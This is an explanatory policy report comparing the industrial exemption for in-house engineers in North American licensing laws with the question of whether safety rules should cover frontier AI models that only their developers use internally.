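# The Industrial Exemption in Engineering Licensing and Safety Rules for AI Models Used Only Inside Their Developers

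## Engineering licences and the internal use of AI models

Every American state and Canadian province licenses engineers, but most of the American laws, along with Ontario's, exempt engineers who work only for their own employer. This industrial exemption separates the engineering a company sells to others from the engineering it does for itself. Lawmakers now face a similar distinction in regulating artificial intelligence. A handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. These frontier developers often use a new model internally months before any customer sees it, and they may never release some models. Lawmakers have to decide whether safety rules should cover a model that only its developer uses, and the engineering laws are an older attempt to address a related problem.

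### What an engineering licence is

A professional engineer (PE) is someone a state has licensed to practise engineering and take legal responsibility for it. The Canadian title is P.Eng. Wyoming passed the first American licensing law in 1907, after its state engineer, Clarence Johnston, found that untrained people were drawing the maps the state used to allocate irrigation water. By 1950 every state had some form of licensing law, according to a history by the licensed engineers' membership body, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE).

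Requirements vary by state, but the *Model Law* (2023) of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of state licensing boards, is fairly representative. It is a draft statute that legislatures may copy. Under it, an applicant needs an accredited engineering degree, four years of engineering work of growing responsibility, five references and passes in two national examinations. A master's degree can replace one of the four years. Candidates usually take the first examination, on the fundamentals of engineering, around graduation. The second tests practice in a particular field. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports that its first-time pass rate in the year to September 2025 was 58% in electrical power and 77% in thermal and fluid systems. NSPE's *100 years engineering licensure* adds that the four years of work should be under a PE, which is difficult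 to arrange for engineers in departments where nobody is licensed.

A state board grants the licence and can revoke it. Governors appoint most board members. Engineers and surveyors hold most of the 623 seats nationwide, and members of the public hold 97. Under the Model Law, a board may fine, suspend or strike off a PE for negligence, incompetence or misconduct, or for taking on work outside the PE's competence. A board can also fine people for practising without a licence, which the Model Law makes a misdemeanour the first time and a felony after that.

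The law assigns responsibility to an individual partly through the concept of responsible charge, which the Model Law defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. Maryland's definition, in FindLaw's text of the *Maryland Code, Business Occupations and Professions § 14-101*, adds that the work must require initiative, professional skill and independent judgment. Unlicensed staff can do much of the work, provided that the PE in responsible charge supervises and verifies it and that they do not make the final decisions.

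The second term is the seal, a stamp with the PE's name, licence number and state. A PE who seals a drawing or report takes responsibility for it, and can lose their licence for sealing work that neither they nor their supervised staff prepared. Only a PE may seal plans and submit them to a public authority for approval, according to NSPE's *The Future of Professional Engineering* (2018), a task-force report that is not official NSPE policy. Most engineering documents never need a seal. But the duty to have a licensed person in responsible charge is much wider than the duty to seal, according to the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024). It typically covers every activity that the statute counts as practice, at any stage of a project.

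Licensing laws regulate people, for example by determining who may design a boiler. Other rules, such as pressure-vessel codes and plant safety regulations, determine whether the boiler is fit to run, and they apply whoever designed it. A vessel may burst even though a PE sealed its design, or meet every standard even though its designer was unlicensed. William Bracken, a PE writing for Florida's licensing board, similarly says that a licence does not guarantee competence and that lacking one is not evidence of incompetence. Licensing adds a check before the work starts and a named person to hold accountable afterwards.

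### The industrial exemption

The industrial exemption is a clause in an engineering licensing law that lets employees do engineering for their employer without a licence. It applies to in-house engineers, who do not offer services to the public, and its conditions vary by jurisdiction.

Industrial companies began to press for such clauses in 1940 and largely succeeded. *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023) reviewed the laws and rules of all fifty states as of January 2023 and found that 38 states exempt manufacturing engineers and 15 exempt people who work in research and development. The Model Law does not exempt in-house engineers, but it makes a smaller concession to their employers. A firm that sells engineering must obtain a certificate of authorization from the board, while a firm that does engineering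 only for itself, its parent or its subsidiary does not need one. No state has adopted the Model Law word for word.

The number of licensed engineers is hard to determine. NCEES counted 1,021,124 engineering licences in 2025, but that total counts an engineer licensed in five states five times. Its count of resident licensees, 537,991, is closer but still too high, because a dozen states and territories report residents and non-residents as a single figure, and NCEES counts them all as residents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Force, mass, mechanisms, and vectors* (2026) lists sixteen engineering occupations that together employed about 1.63 million people in 2024. Dividing the number of resident licensees by the number employed gives 33%, which is probably an overestimate of the share of engineers who hold a licence.

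A household survey gives a lower figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 19.1% of people in architecture and engineering occupations held a licence of some kind. That group also includes architects, who generally need a licence, and technicians, who generally do not. NSPE gives an undated figure of 28%. These figures suggest that somewhere between a fifth and a third of American engineers held a licence in 2025. Swenty and Swenty cite a figure of 30% for 1978, so the share seems to have changed little in half a century.

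A large part of American engineering is lawfully done without a licence, and the industrial exemption for in-house work at manufacturers is one of the main reasons. Other unlicensed engineers work under a PE, which 46 states expressly allow, or for the federal government, which state licensing laws generally do not bind.

### Internal and external deployment

In software, deploying a system means putting it into use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". External deployment, or release, means making it available to anyone else. The International AI Safety Report, which the paper draws on, counts supply to private customers as external deployment, so a model that only one bank uses, under a confidential contract, is still externally deployed.

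Internal deployment also differs from development. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a model under development is still being built, while an internally deployed one is performing tasks and producing value for the company. This distinction can be hard to apply. A research team that tests a half-trained model on real programming problems and keeps the programs that work is arguably doing both.

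Programming is the best-documented internal use. Kwon and Casper report that by January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had put the share of the company's internal code written by AI at about 90%. That figure does not separate unreleased models from ones that customers can also use. Stix and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report, say that models are also used to write the software that trains and runs other models, to help design chips and to prepare training data. Other internal uses have less to do with research. Meta ran a test-writing model, TestGen-LLM, on the code of Instagram and Facebook without offering it to anyone else, and Kwon and Casper expect companies to apply models to user data and business strategy as well.

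The larger ambition is to automate AI research. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set internal goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A company that reached the second goal would have a strong reason to keep the system to itself, because selling access would give its competitors the same advantage. Stix and colleagues think developers may come to withhold their best models for this reason.

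The internal version of a model may also differ from the one customers get. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters on top, but for research they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may have permissions that no customer's copy would receive, such as access to the company's private code or the ability to start a training run. Outsiders cannot easily know how common such arrangements are, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge how much of their own account is conjecture.

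There is a little firm evidence on how long developers keep models in-house. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Stix and colleagues attribute that delay to caution and commend it. Another company, Safe Superintelligence, has announced only one product, a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, it will probably keep every earlier model in-house.

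### The question and two cases

Kwon and Casper observe that regulation borrowed from product markets tends to impose duties when a product is sold or released. Those duties may not apply to a model that its developer never releases. The argument for exempting such a model is that no customer relies on it and the developer has every reason to protect its own premises, but the harm it causes might spread beyond them.

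Writers on internal deployment have looked to other industries for guidance. Stix and colleagues review the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides, experimental aircraft and several other hazards. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants and drug trials, where regulators learn a good deal before anything reaches the public. Their examples don't include engineering licences, but they should, because the industrial exemption is a long-standing legal answer to how far in-house work should escape a rule that binds work for the public.

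In the first, the plant case, a chemical company employs a mechanical engineer who has a degree and long experience but no licence. She redesigns a high-pressure system in the company's own plant, rerouting the pipes, raising the working pressure and changing the relief valves. The company builds and runs the system she designed. Nobody outside the company buys the design or sees the drawings.

Her redesign is clearly engineering under the Model Law, which defines the practice to include designing processes and systems that could affect public safety. As written, the Model Law would let her do the work only with a PE in responsible charge, who would have to verify it and make the final decisions, though the company would not need a certificate. In a state with a broad industrial exemption, she could approve the design herself, even though it would involve the same steam and chemicals.

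In the second case, a developer trains a frontier model and decides not to sell it. For nine months, its staff use the model to write training code for the company's next models. Automated agents, which are programs that run the model and carry out long tasks with little human direction, also write this code. Some of the code gets careful human review and some gets very little. When a better model is ready, the developer retires the old one without having released it. GPT-4 spent less than nine months in-house and Voice Engine spent more, so the only unusual feature of this case is that no release follows.

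In both cases a company does technical work for itself, with its own people and equipment, and does not sell the result. The engineer's exemption covers only her qualifications, so any rules about the pressure system still apply. The developer's staff, by contrast, need no licence, so an exemption for internal use would have to lift duties that attach to the model or to the company that built it.

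## Why in-house engineers were exempted

### From Wyoming to the campaign of 1940

Licensing spread slowly at first, and only three more states passed licensing laws in the ten years after Wyoming's 1907 law, according to Webster's *Registration of Engineers in California* (1947). Some of the resistance came from engineers. The American Society of Civil Engineers supported the Wyoming law but otherwise opposed state licensing until 1910, when it published its own model law, according to Hur, Kleiner and Wang's *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on their Labor Market* (2014).

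By 1920 ten states had licensing laws, but their requirements differed so much that no board accepted another state's licence, according to NCEES (2012). Seven of the ten boards met that year and founded the council that became NCEES. By 1925 the boards were issuing reciprocal cards, which every member state was supposed to honour, and in 1932 the council approved the first version of its Model Law. NSPE was founded two years later, expressly to get a licensing law passed in every state. Mark Golden, its former executive director, wrote in *Who Needs NSPE Anymore?* (2015) that it achieved this in 1947, but he gave the year as 1950 in a column two years later.

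Many of the early laws mattered mainly to civil engineers, who design bridges, dams and buildings for clients and governments. Hur and colleagues say that licensing extended to chemical, electrical, mechanical and petroleum engineers after the Second World War. California regulated only civil engineers from 1929 until 1947, when it added those four branches. Engineers in these branches often worked for factories, refineries and power companies, so each extension brought more of industry's own staff under the law. This may help explain why industry organised when it did.

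The main account of industry's response to the licensing laws is Paul Spinden's law paper *The Enigma of Engineering's Industrial Exemption to Licensure* (2015), which Bracken summarises. Around 1940, the leaders of industrial firms and public utilities began to fight the laws. They asked legislatures to exempt their own employees rather than repeal the laws, and in return the firms would take responsibility for their engineers' work and pay for any negligence. Exemption was probably easier to get than repeal, because it took no clients away from the licensed consultants who had fought for the laws.

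Some exemptions are older than this campaign. Pennsylvania's licensing act of 1921 exempted the officers and employees of corporations engaged in interstate commerce, a category borrowed from the federal railway act of 1887. In *Commonwealth ex rel. v. Humphrey* (1927), a Pennsylvania court struck down the whole act because of that clause. The judges accepted the licensing of engineers, whose miscalculations they thought could cause a "public calamity", but objected that the clause let a railway's engineers do any engineering work anywhere in the state without registering, while the engineers of a purely local company had to register.

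Maryland's law, as printed in Maryland State Archives' *The Annotated Code of the Public General Laws of Maryland* (1939), had a similar clause but limited it to work done as an employee of the corporation. It also exempted regular employees of public utilities, provided they worked on facilities whose safety a state or federal commission already supervised. The campaign of 1940 seems to have extended to industry in general an exemption that some legislatures had already given to railways and utilities.

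### Five arguments for the exemption

Some of the most detailed first-hand statements of industry's case come from Alaska, which ended its exemption in 1990 and considered a bill to restore it in 1995. The file on that bill, Alaska Legislature's *An Act relating to the practice of architecture, engineering, and land surveying* (1995), contains letters and testimony from oil companies, utilities and the state licensing board. The arguments there and elsewhere rest on different premises, and only some of those premises may hold for a given employer.

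The simplest argument for the exemption is that the public doesn't hire in-house engineers. On this view, licensing protects clients who can't tell a good engineer from a fraud, so it has nobody to protect when the only client is the employer. Putting the point in its most extreme form, George Findling of the oil company ARCO Alaska told legislators that licensing "protects the public from shysters".

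The premise is true of the plant case, but the conclusion follows only if clients are the only people an engineer can hurt. Richard Armstrong, who chaired Alaska's licensing board, listed other people at risk: employees, members of the public who enter the company's buildings, and later buyers of those buildings. Webster cited a Los Angeles factory that blew up in February 1947, killing 15 people and injuring at least 151, after chemicals were mishandled under the supervision of a man who had posed as a chemical engineer. Webster concluded that engineers have responsibilities beyond their immediate employment.

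The Los Angeles explosion also bears on the argument that employers can judge competence for themselves. A company sees its engineers' work every day and can check their references, whereas a licensing board sees an application and two examination results. If the company is the better judge, the licence adds nothing. ARCO and the engineering arm of Raytheon made this argument to the Alaska legislature in wording so similar that they had presumably shared a draft. The Pennsylvania judges of 1927 had accepted a version of it for government, because they thought a legislature could reasonably assume that federal agencies hired only qualified engineers. They found no comparable justification for exempting the interstate corporations. The argument is most convincing for a large company whose senior engineers can assess the junior ones. It is much less convincing for a small factory hiring its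 only chemist, and it doesn't show that managers will listen to the competent people they have hired.

Liability was central to the bargain Spinden describes. If a firm must pay for the harm its engineers cause, it has a reason to prevent that harm and the victims have somebody to sue, so licensing is unnecessary. *Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement from the public affairs arm of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers endorsed, is a modern version of this argument. It supports the exemption for companies with proper insurance and adequate safety procedures, on the ground that they have a stake in the safety of their own operations. The insurance condition matters because a firm that can't pay for a disaster has less to lose from causing one.

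Stuart Walesh, a civil engineer and consultant who campaigns against the exemptions, replies that compensation comes too late. In Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (2022), he notes that the families of the 346 people who died in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX would receive an average of about $1.45 million each, and he asks whether any sum would be enough. This only partly answers the argument, because the threat of having to pay is also meant to prevent accidents. His stronger example is the Ford Pinto. He says that Ford's engineers learned they could remove the risk of fuel-tank explosions for $11 a car, and that the company decided it would be cheaper to settle the claims. In a case like that, the threat of having to pay doesn't prevent accidents even when the company calculates its costs correctly.

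Findling's preferred argument was that building codes, fire inspections and environmental rules already protect the public from the results of engineering, so the state doesn't need to check the designer too. Maryland's clause for utilities followed the same logic in 1939. The argument works only where another regulator exists, and Findling acknowledged that the parties in Alaska were still trying to draft language for places that some of them believed had no such state or local agency.

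Armstrong thought the argument failed even where there was a regulator. Fire marshals and safety inspectors, he wrote, give plans a cursory review, lack specialists in every discipline and rely on the designer's seal as evidence that somebody competent has verified the calculations, which they don't do themselves. If he was right, removing the licensed engineer would also weaken the inspection. As president of a consulting engineering firm, Armstrong had an interest in the matter, but he did suggest exempting work according to its risk. He thought most cable television and telecommunications designs under 120 volts could probably go without a licensed engineer if they followed the applicable codes.

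The remaining argument is that state licensing fits a manufacturer's business badly, because a licence is valid only in the state that issued it, while a manufacturer may design a product in one state, build it in another and sell it in all fifty. The Alaska file quotes exemptions from 37 other states, and only six of them depend on interstate business. *Should Engineers Be Licensed?* (2013), a column on the trade site Design World, therefore oversimplifies when it treats interstate business as the essence of the exemption, which it says applies when a firm sells its products outside the state.

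ASME makes a more practical version of the point, that an engineer in charge of work in several states needs several licences, each with its own continuing education rules. The society sees no gain in safety from this duplication. It would reconsider its support for the exemption if the great majority of boards adopted a simple system for recognising one another's licences. This is a considerable concession, because it makes the border problem a reason to make licences portable rather than to exempt engineers. The state boards had met in 1920 to solve the same problem.

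Cost also came up in the Alaskan testimony. ARCO warned that without the exemption Alaska would become less competitive and probably lose jobs, and a director of a telephone company wrote that his firm had built its lines for forty years without needing a licensed engineer for routine work. But cost alone can't justify an exemption, because any safety rule costs something. Whether requiring licenses is worth the money depends on how much protection it adds, which is the subject of the other arguments.

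### The political explanation

A less flattering explanation has little to do with the merits of these arguments. Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, reports that some people regard the exemption as the compromise that eased industry's resistance to the original licensing laws. On this account, legislators exempted the staff of the largest employers of engineers because they could not otherwise get the laws past those employers.

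Bargaining seems to have shaped the details of some exemptions. In California in 1947, the last amendment to the licensing bill replaced mining engineers with petroleum engineers, and the final act exempted employees of the communications industry. Webster, who favoured the law, attributed the communications clause to "applied lobbying technique". *Cost and Conscience*, a blog post from the construction trade magazine ENR, describes the writing of these laws as extremely political. Its later examples include a New Jersey exemption for telecommunications companies and exemptions for NASA in Texas and Florida.

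The dates only partly support the political explanation. It fits laws that contained an exemption from the start, as Pennsylvania's did. But many states had already passed their laws by 1940, so industry there could no longer offer its consent in exchange for an exemption. Golden also says that many exemptions have grown since then, which a single founding compromise can't explain. More likely, industry bargained over new laws and lobbied to amend old ones, using the same arguments for both. Lobbying explains why the exemptions are so uneven, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. A telephone company that won an exemption by lobbying could still have had a regulator overseeing its equipment.

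### The case for a duty above the employer

NSPE has opposed the exemptions for decades. In 2015 its policy was to phase them out, and its *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) now recommends eliminating them. The policy would require licences only for engineers in responsible charge of work that could affect public health or safety, although the Design World column says NSPE wants every engineer to hold one. In the plant case, the policy would have the same effect as the Model Law.

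NSPE's argument is more about loyalty than skill. Unlicensed engineers and PEs both answer to their employers, but a PE also has a legal duty to protect the public, which a licensing board can enforce. NSPE wants at least one person in the chain of decisions to have both the technical knowledge and a duty to put safety above everything else. None of the five arguments for the exemption really addresses this point, because a company may be an excellent judge of engineers, hire the best ones, and still overrule them when a deadline approaches.

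Walesh makes the same case by listing disasters at organisations that didn't have to put licensed engineers in charge, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He argues that exempt organisations tend to develop a culture that puts profit before safety, and that nobody would let a hospital perform surgery without a licensed physician in charge. But he lists only failures and gives no accident rates for exempt firms or for firms with PEs in charge, so the two can't be compared. He admits that nobody has proved statistically that the exemptions cause deaths, though he believes it could be done, and says he relies on engineering judgement in the meantime.

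Challenger also fits his argument poorly. He himself reports that a lead engineer at Morton Thiokol, the contractor, warned that low temperatures made the launch dangerous, and that managers told the engineer to think like a manager. The engineer knew about the danger but lacked the power to stop the launch. A licence would have given him that power only if the launch had required his approval, and it might not have saved his job. Elden points out in *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public* that American employers can generally dismiss an engineer for any reason. Elden also wants to end the exemptions, but argues that engineers with a duty to the public need legal protection when they act on it, including support from the licensing boards.

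Defenders of the exemption often reply with Bracken's point that a licence doesn't guarantee competence. Hackaday's *Beware Common Sense Engineering* (2016) gives the example of a building collapse that killed 114 people and injured 216, for which an engineering firm and several of its engineers were held responsible. Walesh accepts that disasters happen under licensed engineers and claims only that they are less likely, so the reply doesn't refute his claim. It also doesn't address the question of loyalty. The example does show that engineers with a legal duty to the public can still make fatal mistakes.

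Licensed engineers might also want to end the exemption to raise their own pay, since requiring licences for more jobs should make licence holders scarcer. Hur and colleagues present a model in which stricter licensing raises wages this way, but when they examined civil, electrical and industrial engineers from 2001 to 2012, they found only small effects on wages and hours. The exemptions already existed in the labour market they studied, so abolishing them could have a larger effect. In 1995 more than 44% of civil engineers held a licence, compared with about 9% of electrical engineers. Without the exemption, electrical engineering would have had to license far more people than civil engineering, or put far more work under its few licence holders.

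## The tests that decide which in-house work is exempt

Legislatures use six main tests to define exempt in-house engineering: who does the work, whom it is for, what is being engineered, where the work is done, whether anyone offers engineering to the public, and what title the engineer uses. Some states add conditions about safety. An engineer who fails any test her state applies needs a licence or has to work under a licensed professional engineer, so small differences in wording can decide whether a licensed engineer reviews a dangerous redesign.

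### Who does the work, and for whom

West Virginia's exemption is among the simplest. FindLaw's *West Virginia Code Chapter 30. Professions and Occupations § 30-13-24. Exemptions* shows that it covers a "regular full-time employee" who works "solely and exclusively" for the employer. Under this wording, an engineer who took private clients at weekends would seem to lose the exemption for her day job too. Florida and Mississippi also require regular full-time employment. The requirement fits the bargain industry offered around 1940, because the company that directs the engineer is also responsible for her mistakes.

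Companies also hire engineers through staffing agencies and buy designs from consultants. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Engineering Practice Act* covers agency staff by exempting full-time employees and "other personnel under the direct supervision and control of the business entity". But under the Texas Board of Professional Engineers' *EAOR #34, Policy Advisory Request Regarding the Industry Exemption* (2014), a consulting company that serves an industrial client must register as an engineering firm, even if it consists of one PE working alone. A PE must do the work or directly supervise it, and must seal the final version. The board was replying to someone who had described a prevalent view in South Texas that engineering companies needed neither PEs nor seals when the client was an industrial firm, and it rejected that view.

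The board treated agency workers differently because the client directs them. They need no licence, and the agency need not register, because it supplies workers, not engineering services. A consulting firm may lend out its unlicensed staff on the same terms if the client has exclusive control of them. In Texas, the exemption therefore depends on who directs the engineer, regardless of who pays her salary. The weakness of this test is that the Act doesn't require the client's supervisor to know any engineering.

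Unlike Texas, California extends the exemption to consultants. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6747*, the exempt "employees" of an industrial corporation include consultants, temporary staff and people hired through third-party contracts. A consultant in California therefore doesn't need the registered firm, licence and seal that Texas would require, unless the work is civil engineering, which the exemption doesn't cover. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that employers can judge competence for themselves, since a company may know little more about a new consultant than any other customer would. It fits the liability argument better, because the company still owns the plant and has to pay if it explodes.

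In the Florida statute that Bracken quotes, the exemption for ordinary manufacturers covers only their full-time employees, but the exemption for defence, space and aerospace companies also covers their subcontractors and independent contractors.

The exemption can also extend beyond a single company to its affiliates. California covers work connected with the products, systems or services of a corporation's affiliates, and Mississippi covers work on facilities that affiliates own. Under either rule, a large industrial group could run what amounts to an engineering consultancy for its own subsidiaries without its staff needing licenses.

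### What the work is on, and where

Some states exempt work on the employer's premises, and others exempt work on its products. West Virginia's exemption applies to property that the employer owns, leases or has some other interest in. Florida's applies to the design, fabrication and servicing of manufactured products. An engineer at a Florida pump maker may design its pumps under the exemption, but on a strict reading it doesn't cover redesigning the factory. In Florida, the engineer in the plant case would probably need a PE, unless the board accepted that process piping is part of fabricating the product.

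Florida's choice is strange if the exemption rests on the idea that in-house work doesn't reach the public, because the pumps go to customers while the factory stays where it is. Bracken's explanation is that product safety standards and product liability protect the customers instead. On that view, the exemption depends more on whether some other protection exists than on how far the work is from the public.

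Texas exempts both kinds of work. For work on a company's premises, the exemption covers "reasonable modifications" to existing buildings, facilities and fixtures, but only where the general public has no access. It does not cover new buildings, and presumably does not cover changes to a factory's visitor centre. Keeping the public out reduces the number of people a falling beam could hit, but it does much less to protect people outside the site from an explosion or a gas leak.

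Texas exempts activities related only to the research, development, design, production or service of products. It counts software, firmware and semiconductor devices as manufactured products, along with oil and gas production and transport. The clause doesn't require the company to sell the product, so it at least arguably covers a program that its maker uses only internally. A sunset clause would have ended the Act in September 2025 unless the legislature continued the licensing board, but Public.Law's *Chapter 1001 Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* still lists the exemption.

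Mississippi is stricter about the kind of work. Its statute, as published by FindLaw, names research and development corporations alongside manufacturers and railways, but exempts their employees only for work on existing works, equipment, systems and processes. The company needs a PE for original plant, system or process design, except for routine extensions that leave the integrity of the original design intact. This distinction makes sense if a PE designed the original plant, but the exemption doesn't require that.

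South Carolina tried to limit its exemption to a single industry but abandoned the limit within a year. In April 2013 a bill that would have exempted any manufacturer's engineering was moving quickly through the state House. According to NSPE's *South Carolina PEs Push Back Against Industrial Exemption Bill* (2013), two legislators who were also licensed engineers alerted the state's engineering society and its licensing board. The board's chair, Theresa Hodge, told a Senate committee that no industry representative had raised the matter when the board reviewed its statutes the year before. The final act exempted only engineering for companies that hold a federal certificate to produce aircraft, which NSPE reported as a success for the engineers' lobbying.

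The success lasted ten months, until an act of April 2014 exempted manufacturers' staff. The code published by the South Carolina Legislature shows that the exemption covers the research, design, production, installation and servicing of the manufacturer's products, except where a statute, regulation or building code expressly requires a PE's seal. It defines a manufacturer as a company that makes "tangible personal property", so a software company that could rely on the Texas clause could not rely on this one. The aircraft clause remains in force and is still useful to the industry because it covers anyone who provides engineering to the aircraft maker, apparently including outside contractors.

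Most states don't explicitly exempt research from licensing. In those states, whether a researcher needs a license depends on what the researcher does. The Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2012) explained this when David Conner, a PE, asked whether unlicensed engineering professors broke the law by doing research.

The board noted that Alabama's law doesn't list research as engineering practice. The law does list investigation, evaluation, planning and design, and the board held that professors who do any of these need a licence or a PE's direct supervision. The definition covers such work only so far as it involves safeguarding life, health or property. It therefore probably excludes writing a paper on heat transfer, but probably includes designing a full-size pressure system for an experiment. Calling the work research doesn't exempt it in Alabama,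 though in Texas it can be enough to exempt a manufacturer's staff.

### Conditions about safety

According to FindLaw's text of the statute, Virginia exempts engineering on property that a firm owns or leases, "unless the public health or safety is involved". Read literally, the condition removes most of the exemption, because public health and safety are the reason for licensing engineers. Work on a high-pressure chemical system would seem not to qualify. The company might reply that its workers aren't "the public", and the statute doesn't settle whether they are.

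Virginia also exempts employees of corporations engaged in interstate commerce, the category that the Pennsylvania court rejected in 1927. The clause then mentions facilities that the State Corporation Commission regulates, but the grammar doesn't make clear whether this limit applies to every interstate corporation or only to the public service corporations named in the same sentence. If it applies only to public service corporations, a chemical company that sells across state lines could avoid the safety condition.

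Mississippi requires a safety review of anything the exempt engineer modifies. The review must confirm that the construction and equipment follow the design specifications, and that safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place. This is a real but limited check, because the statute doesn't say who must carry out the review, and a plant can meet specifications that are themselves wrong. The engineer's work must also comply with her company's requirements, which makes those internal rules a condition of the exemption.

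The Mississippi board can exempt further tasks case by case if it thinks this would neither endanger public health and welfare nor leave "the engineering profession diminished". The second condition protects engineers, which lends some support to the suspicion that licensing boards guard their members' interests.

Legislatures have also kept ways to require a PE for particular work without repealing the exemption. In West Virginia and Mississippi, the exemption does not apply where another law requires a PE. In Texas, the board may require a PE to design and seal certain products that the public uses. A Texas PE who builds a manufacturer's product into somebody else's facility may also require the manufacturer to supply sealed plans.

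### Offers to the public and job titles

Every licensing exemption in Texas requires that the person not offer engineering services to the public. West Virginia and Mississippi have similar conditions. In Texas, utility employees also lose the exemption if they have final authority over designs for fixed works on other people's property, or over designs available to the public.

The rules on job titles are meant to stop people mistaking an in-house engineer for a PE. Florida lets exempt staff call themselves engineers, but not "licensed engineer", "registered engineer" or anything else that implies a licence. West Virginia permits job titles that don't suggest an offer of professional services. Alabama's board thought an unlicensed professor might break the law by using the word "engineer" in a research proposal, but it accepted "member of the Electrical Engineering Department".

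In the opinion *JC-0525*, John Cornyn, then attorney general of Texas, concluded that an unlicensed employee could not put "engineer" on her business card, even if that was her job title. The statute, published by Public.Law as *Occ. Code Section 1001.301*, now allows it, provided she doesn't offer engineering to the public or use the title outside the scope of her exemption.

Someone who claims the Texas exemption and has represented herself, even indirectly, as legally qualified to practise engineering cannot claim it again for ten years. The same section does not remove the exemption from an engineer whose design is dangerous.

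### Canada and the United Kingdom

Ontario's exception is narrower than most American ones. Section 12(3)(a) of the Government of Ontario's *Professional Engineers Act* (1990) lets an employee do engineering without a licence on machinery or equipment that her employer will use in its own facilities to make its own products. It does not cover equipment "of a structural nature", the building, its steel frame or the products themselves. A separate clause exempts the design of tools and dies. An unlicensed engineer at an Ontario pump maker may therefore redesign the production line but may not rely on section 12(3)(a) to design the pump, which is roughly the reverse of Florida's rule.

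Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Ontario government decides to keep controversial "industrial exemption"* (2015) described Ontario as the only province with such an exemption for plant employees. Ontario had just abandoned a plan to repeal it. Elsewhere, the rules differ mainly in whether the employer needs permission as well as the engineer. In Newfoundland and Labrador, anyone who practises engineering must register, but a company needs a permit only if it offers engineering outside its own organisation, according to the *Guideline for Permit Holders and Companies Employing Engineers and Geoscientists* (2024) from PEGNL, the province's engineering regulator. The American Model Law makes the same distinction.

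British Columbia requires a permit even for purely internal work. In *About Firm Regulation*, the provincial regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, lists manufacturers and high-tech firms among those covered, and it counts even a registered engineer's advice to a colleague. The requirement began on 2 July 2021, according to NAPEG, the regulator for the Northwest Territories and Nunavut. In British Columbia, the engineer in the plant case could not approve her own redesign, and her employer would need a permit even if she were licensed.

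The permit regulates how the firm manages engineering. Within a year of registering, the firm must have a written plan for ethics, quality management and continuing education, after which the regulator can audit it on a schedule based on risk. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Firm Practice FAQs* add that a registered professional must take responsibility for the firm's compliance. An executive with authority to bind the firm must also sign up, and the same person may fill both roles. The annual fee is $500 multiplied by the square root of the number of registered professionals, so a firm with 25 pays $2,500 and a firm with 100 pays $5,000. The regulator estimates about eight hours of training, four or more hours to write the plan, and one or two hours a year after that. Those time estimates look low for a large manufacturer, but the fees are small.

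The United Kingdom has no general need for an industrial exemption because it doesn't generally restrict who may practise engineering. The Engineering Council's *Recognition in the UK* lists four protected titles, including Chartered Engineer, and describes registration as desirable in many fields but not mandatory. Anyone may use the plain word "engineer". The Engineering Council explains elsewhere that the restricted jobs are mostly safety-related ones, which statutes, regulations or industry standards reserve for approved people. *Engineering Council marks 40 years of regulating the UK engineering profession*, from BINDT, the British institute for non-destructive testing, gives aircraft maintenance, gas fitting and railway signalling as examples. North American laws, by contrast, require a licence to practise engineering and then exempt particular employers.

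The table compares the rules for ordinary industrial firms and leaves out the special clauses for utilities and aerospace. Statutory wording doesn't settle every case. According to NSPE (2014), the NCEES task force that tabulated the American exemptions in 2013 consulted the state boards as well as the statutes and rules.

| Jurisdiction | Who may work without a licence | On what | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
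| Texas | Full-time employees and other staff under the firm's direct control | Existing premises closed to the public; the firm's products, including research and software | Only "reasonable" changes to premises; no offers to the public |
| California | Employees, including consultants and contract staff | Work connected with the firm's products, systems or services | No civil engineering |
| Florida | Regular full-time employees | Manufactured products | No clear cover for the firm's own plant |
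| Virginia | Individuals and firms | Property they own or lease | No work that involves public health or safety; separate clause for interstate corporations |
| West Virginia | Regular full-time employees working only for the firm | Property in which the firm has an interest | Nothing offered to the public |
| Mississippi | Regular full-time employees | Existing works, systems and processes | No original design; safety review of modifications |
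| South Carolina | Full-time employees and other staff under the firm's direct control | The firm's tangible products, including research | No work that expressly requires a seal |
| Ontario | Employees | Production machinery in the employer's facilities | No structural equipment |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | No comparable exemption | None | Firm needs a permit only for outside work |
| British Columbia | No comparable exemption | None | Firm needs a permit even for internal work |
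| United Kingdom | Anyone, in most fields | Most engineering | Some safety-related work reserved; four protected titles |

### The plant case in four jurisdictions

The plant case is easiest to answer in California. The unlicensed engineer redesigning her employer's high-pressure system can approve the design herself, because her employer is a manufacturer, the work concerns its own systems, and pipes and valves are mechanical engineering. She would need a PE only if the redesign included civil engineering, for example if a heavier vessel needed a new foundation. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 6731* defines civil engineering to include foundations, framed structures and buildings. The answer would be the same if the company hired an outside consultant for the piping, because California counts the consultant as an employee.

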